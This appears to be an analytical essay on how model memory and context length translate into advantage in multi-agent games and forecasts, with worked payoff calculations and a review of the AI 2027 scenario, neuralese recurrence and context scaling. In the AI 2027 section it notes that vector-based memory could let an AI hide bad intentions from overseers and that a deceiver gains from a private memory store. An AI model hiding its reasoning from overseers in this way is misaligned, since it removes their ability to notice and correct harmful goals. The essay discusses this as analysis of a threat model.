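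Liu and colleagues call the long-memory players "grudge-holders", but cooperating less could mean these players were exploiting their partners or avoiding exploitation. The published results don't include separate payoffs for the two players. In those results, player 1 also always has the short history and player 2 the long one. The trust game's payoffs differ between the two roles, so role could account for part of the gap in cooperation.

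The public goods game is more informative because we can calculate each player's payoff from the published contribution rates. If the three players contribute in shares c₁, c₂ and c₃ of the rounds, player 1 earns an average of

1 − c₁ + (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) / 2

points per round. In one test, a GPT-OSS-20B player with a short history contributed in 37.7% of rounds, while two with long histories contributed in 5.0% each. The short-memory player earned 1 − 0.377 + 0.477 / 2, or about 0.86 points. The others earned 1 − 0.05 + 0.477 / 2, or about 1.19.

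The same calculation gives these payoffs for all five models:

| Model | Short-memory player against two with long memories | Long-memory players in the same game | All three with long memories | All three with short memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.27 | 1.32 | 1.25 | 1.32 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.86 | 1.19 | 1.11 | 1.24 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.44 | 1.45 | 1.23 | 1.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.25 | 1.38 |
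| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The long-memory players clearly outscored the short-memory player with GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral 7B, but barely or not at all with the other models. Even with GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral 7B, the long-memory players earned less than players did when all three had short memories.

We can estimate what a player gains from its own memory by comparing the first and third columns of payoffs, because its two opponents see 80 rounds in both. Extending the player's history from 2 rounds to 80 raises its payoff by 0.24 points with GPT-OSS-20B and 0.12 with Mistral 7B, but lowers it by 0.22 with Llama 4 Scout and barely changes it with the other two models. The return exponents range from about −0.04 to 0.07.

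Chance could easily change these figures. When all three GPT-OSS-20B players had long memories, they contributed in 21.2% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 22.3 points. In the main experiment, the rate was 5.2%, which would make the payoff 1.03 instead of 1.11. The figure for Llama 4 Scout is almost as uncertain.

It is also doubtful that memory itself produced the gains. In this game, a player who contributes less than the others always earns more than they do, and contributing nothing requires no memory. If the two long-memory GPT-OSS-20B players had each kept contributing in 5.0% of rounds, a third player who never contributed would have earned 1.05 points, which is most of the apparent gain from the longer history.

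Players with a long memory also had little extra to discover in these games, because all the players were copies of one model and none followed a pattern that only a long record could reveal. A fairer test of advantage would include opponents with patterns of known length, such as those in matching pennies, and give players histories both shorter and longer than the pattern. It would also swap the players' roles, report each side's payoffs and, for comparison, include a simple strategy that needs no memory.

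## Using a memory result in a forecast

A forecaster can turn a result about memory into a prediction with a short calculation. With mid-range values, two years of growth in the context window raises a player's chance of beating an otherwise equal opponent from 50% to about 51%. This estimate depends much more on the return exponent and how quickly opponents catch up than on the size of the window.

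### AI 2027 and memory without words

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a sudden jump in ability that comes partly from memory. In March 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain develops "neuralese recurrence and memory". Its models carry their thoughts forward as vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of as text. Their long-term memory also consists of vectors, and many agents can share it.

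The argument for neuralese is that text carries little information. A token carries about 16.6 bits, as in the coin-toss example, while the vectors inside a model contain thousands of numbers. Feeding those vectors back into the model's early layers could pass on over 1,000 times as much information. But this figure is an upper limit on the information passed on, not a measure of how much better the model would reason.

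Kokotajlo and colleagues thought that AI companies had not yet adopted neuralese because it slows training. An ordinary model can practise predicting every token of a known sentence at once, but a model with neuralese has to go through the sentence one token at a time. They expected the benefits of neuralese to look much better relative to its drawbacks by April 2027.

It is hard to tell how much of the jump comes from memory, because OpenBrain discovers a better training method at the same time, and the two together produce an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. The forecast of when such an AI would arrive was based on a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, with no separate term for memory. The scenario relies on neuralese more for secrecy, because people can't easily read the vectors and so have more trouble noticing bad intentions. As in the Hangman experiments,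 a deceiver benefits because the store is private, and it needn't be large.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress at about 65% of the pace predicted in the scenario, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) later put it at 70–90%. These figures cover many predictions and don't test the one about memory. The update bases its forecasts on how much AI speeds up programmers, AI companies' revenue and the length of coding tasks, but not on memory.

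The events closest to the predicted breakthrough came in autumn 2026. According to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", which lets a model think more before writing each token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If he is right, the model still has to write down much of its reasoning, and Hashim calls the change at most a very small step towards neuralese.

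ByteDance's *Recycler* (October 2026) is closer to what the scenario describes. It feeds the model's internal state from the previous token into the next step, and outperformed models with two to three times as many parameters. This adds almost nothing to the cost of generating text, but Kokotajlo and colleagues objected to the cost of training.

In August 2025, the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) was June 2027. By November, when more people had answered, Metaculus showed an estimate of December 2027. Even an early release would not prove that neuralese makes models much more capable. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that many details of the AI 2027 scenario were individually unlikely, so a late release would not refute the rest of it.

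*My AI Predictions for 2027* makes a much less dramatic forecast, in which models keep reasoning in text and improve mainly through advances such as better memory, reasoning and agency. It also predicts that people will broadly acknowledge that language models are reaching a plateau. That plateau has not appeared so far. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of logic puzzles and generalisation, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

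### Continual learning and context scaling

A model's weights normally stay the same after release, so it doesn't learn from each week's work the way a new employee does. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* (2025) describes this lack of continual learning as one of the biggest limits on the usefulness of AI. A model that could read 10 billion tokens might get around it by keeping its entire work history in its context.

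Epoch AI estimated that context lengths were growing 30-fold a year. If the million-token window of February 2024 had grown at that rate, it would have passed 10 billion tokens by November 2026. The leading windows have stayed near a million. Epoch AI did warn that such long contexts would need much better hardware and algorithms to be fast and affordable. Continual learning may still be as important a problem as the argument claims, but companies have not tackled it with longer windows.

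*Context Scaling*, which Xipeng Qiu updated in August 2026, treats access to information as a third thing to invest in, alongside training and reasoning time. Qiu distinguishes four reasons why a model might lack what it needs:

- The system can't reach the information.
- A summary or conversion has distorted it.
- The system left it out of the context or put it in a bad place.
- It is in the context, but the model fails to use it.

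A longer context window helps directly only when the system would otherwise leave something out for lack of room. Qiu therefore also counts search tools, records and memory systems as context scaling, and notes that filling a million-token window with static documents may add little.

The paper contains no experiments, but Qiu makes predictions that others can test. He predicts that better access to information will improve results even when the model and its reasoning time stay the same. If that gain disappears in controlled tests, Qiu accepts that there is no reason to treat context scaling as a separate programme. He also predicts that stronger models will benefit less from help with selecting and summarising text, but will still need access to current information. A longer window helped very little in Belcak and colleagues' software repairs, but this doesn't refute the first prediction,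 because their agents could read the project's files whatever the window's size.

### Whether institutions set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations will change more slowly, and that this slower change will determine how fast AI affects society. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years.

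The same limit could apply to a gain from memory. Suppose buying a company takes 20 weeks, with four spent reading contracts and 16 spent waiting for lenders, boards and regulators. A model that reads the contracts ten times as fast would shorten the purchase only to 16.4 weeks.

*AI 2027* also includes bottlenecks. OpenBrain's AI programmers do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed, yet they make algorithmic progress only four times as fast. The two sides disagree about how much these bottlenecks will matter and whether advanced AI will remove them. The argument that slow institutions will hold AI back is weakest when software agents compete without waiting for anyone's approval, as in automated bidding.

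Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. Most of the return exponents measured so far come from tasks with checkable answers, so a forecaster should be less confident when applying them to negotiation or long-term strategy.

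### Working through the calculation

The calculation compares two players who start out equal, one of whom gets each improvement in memory first. It has five steps:

1. Estimate W, the factor by which the context window will grow over the forecast period.
2. Multiply W by S, the change in the share of the window that the model can use for the task. The result, U, is the growth in usable memory.
3. Apply the return exponent b for the outcome in question. The player's ability grows by a factor of Uᵇ.
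4. Work out the opponent's growth in the same way. If the opponent is L months behind in a forecast of T months, and memory grows steadily, its ability grows by a factor of U^(b × (T − L) / T).
5. Divide the player's growth by the opponent's to get the advantage, A. As before, take each player's chance of winning to be its share of their combined ability, which is A / (1 + A) for the player.

A two-year forecast might assume that the window grows fourfold, the usable share doubles, the exponent b is 0.05 and the opponent is six months behind. Usable memory then grows by a factor of 4 × 2 = 8. The player's ability grows by a factor of 8^0.05, or about 1.110, and the opponent's by 8^(0.05 × 18/24), or about 1.081. The player's advantage is 1.110 / 1.081, or about 1.026, which gives a 50.6% chance of winning.

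The table gives illustrative low, middle and high values for each input. The last column shows how the chance of winning changes when one input goes from low to high and the others stay at their middle values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in the window (W) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 50.2% to 51.1% |
| Change in the usable share (S) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 50.4% to 50.9% |
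| Return exponent (b) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 50.0% to 53.9% |
| Opponent's lag (L) | 0 months | 6 months | 24 months | 50.0% to 52.6% |

With every input at its low value, the chance of winning is 50%. With every input at its high value, it is 78%.

The low value for the window assumes that it stays the same size, and the high value assumes that it goes back to doubling every six months. Six months is close to the lag between the best American and Chinese models, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimates at about four to six months. An opponent who can rent the same model has no lag.

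The usable share may not keep rising. Shi, Ma and colleagues argue in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* that the amount of training data determines an optimal context length and, in some cases, limits the benefit of exceeding it. They also found in tests on RULER that giving a model more context could increase its errors, although larger models were less affected. A forecaster should therefore measure the usable share on the model in question.

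The exponent affects the answer most, partly because its range is so wide. Its high value of 0.3 is well above 0.07, the top of the range from the public goods game, to allow for contests in which a player can learn more about the opponent from a long record. If 0.07 were the highest plausible value, the exponent could raise the chance of winning only to 50.9%, and the opponent's lag would affect the answer most.

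The rule for turning ability into a chance of winning is also an assumption. In some contests, a small difference in ability decides the result far more often than this rule implies. If the odds of winning rose with the tenth power of the advantage, the middle values would give a 56% chance of winning instead of 50.6%.

A forecaster wouldn't need this rule if they had win rates from contests between players with unequal memories. Suppose a player with 40 times the opponent's memory wins 55% of games. Its odds of winning are 55 / 45, or 1.22, so the return exponent for the odds is log 1.22 / log 40, or about 0.05. The forecaster can then estimate the odds in another contest by raising the ratio of the players' memories to that exponent.

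### Errors that inflate the answer

If a forecast's memory figure comes from a product page, with no task or score threshold named, it is probably the advertised window. In the earlier example, the window grew fivefold but usable memory only doubled. With an exponent of 0.05, the predicted gain in ability is about 8% using the window and 3.5% using usable memory.

Using an exponent from a retrieval test to predict strategic success can cause a larger error. A model that can use twice as much text may find twice as many facts, which gives an exponent of 1. Using that exponent in the middle case raises the predicted chance of winning from 50.6% to 63%. A forecaster can catch this mistake by checking whether the test behind the exponent included an opponent who was trying to win.

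A forecaster can also easily count the same progress twice, once as memory and once as reasoning. Suppose a new model scores 1.3 times as high as the old one, and a controlled test shows that memory accounts for a factor of 1.1. Everything else accounts for a factor of 1.3 / 1.1, or about 1.18. A forecaster who multiplies the full 1.3 by another 1.1 for memory predicts a factor of 1.43. If the separate contributions multiply to more than the total gain, the forecaster has counted some progress twice. Using a trend in the length of coding tasks carries the same risk, because the trend already includes any gains from better memory.

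*Context Scaling* cites relative gains of 20–41% from training a model to search for information, but that work changed training, reasoning time and access to information at once, so a forecaster can't attribute the gain to memory alone. Controlled tests of the kind Qiu calls for avoid this problem.

### When a task becomes possible only once its material fits

A single exponent describes smooth growth, but some tasks are impossible until the model can use all the necessary material at once. Suppose a model needs 300,000 tokens in view to find a conflict between several contracts. Doubling its usable memory from 100,000 to 200,000 tokens wouldn't help, but doubling it again to 400,000 could make the task possible.

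An average over many tasks can hide these jumps. In this invented example, a model succeeds at 80% of the tasks whose material fits and at none of the others:

| Usable memory in tokens | Tasks whose material fits | Success rate | Return exponent since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 50% | 40% | |
| 100,000 | 80% | 64% | 0.29 |
| 500,000 | 95% | 76% | 0.11 |
| 2,500,000 | 100% | 80% | 0.03 |

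The averages look like smoothly diminishing returns, although the chance of success on each task jumps from zero to 80% at some point. The exponents in the last column can be used to forecast the average, but an exponent of 0.03 would badly mislead someone worried about one dangerous ability in the last 5% of tasks.

A forecaster who applies one exponent to every task, without checking how much material each requires, has probably ignored thresholds. The forecaster should list the tasks that matter and estimate how much of the material for each must be in view at once. This can be far less than the total, since an agent may be able to search files or work from summaries. Testing a smaller version of the task with memory caps just above and just below the estimate would show whether the success rate jumps there.

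Thresholds also affect how much an opponent's lag matters, and for how long. If one company's model can find the conflict between the contracts six months before a rival's can, the company has a large advantage during those months in any deal that depends on finding it. The advantage ends when the rival's model crosses the same threshold, unless the company has already used it to gain something lasting, such as a signed contract.
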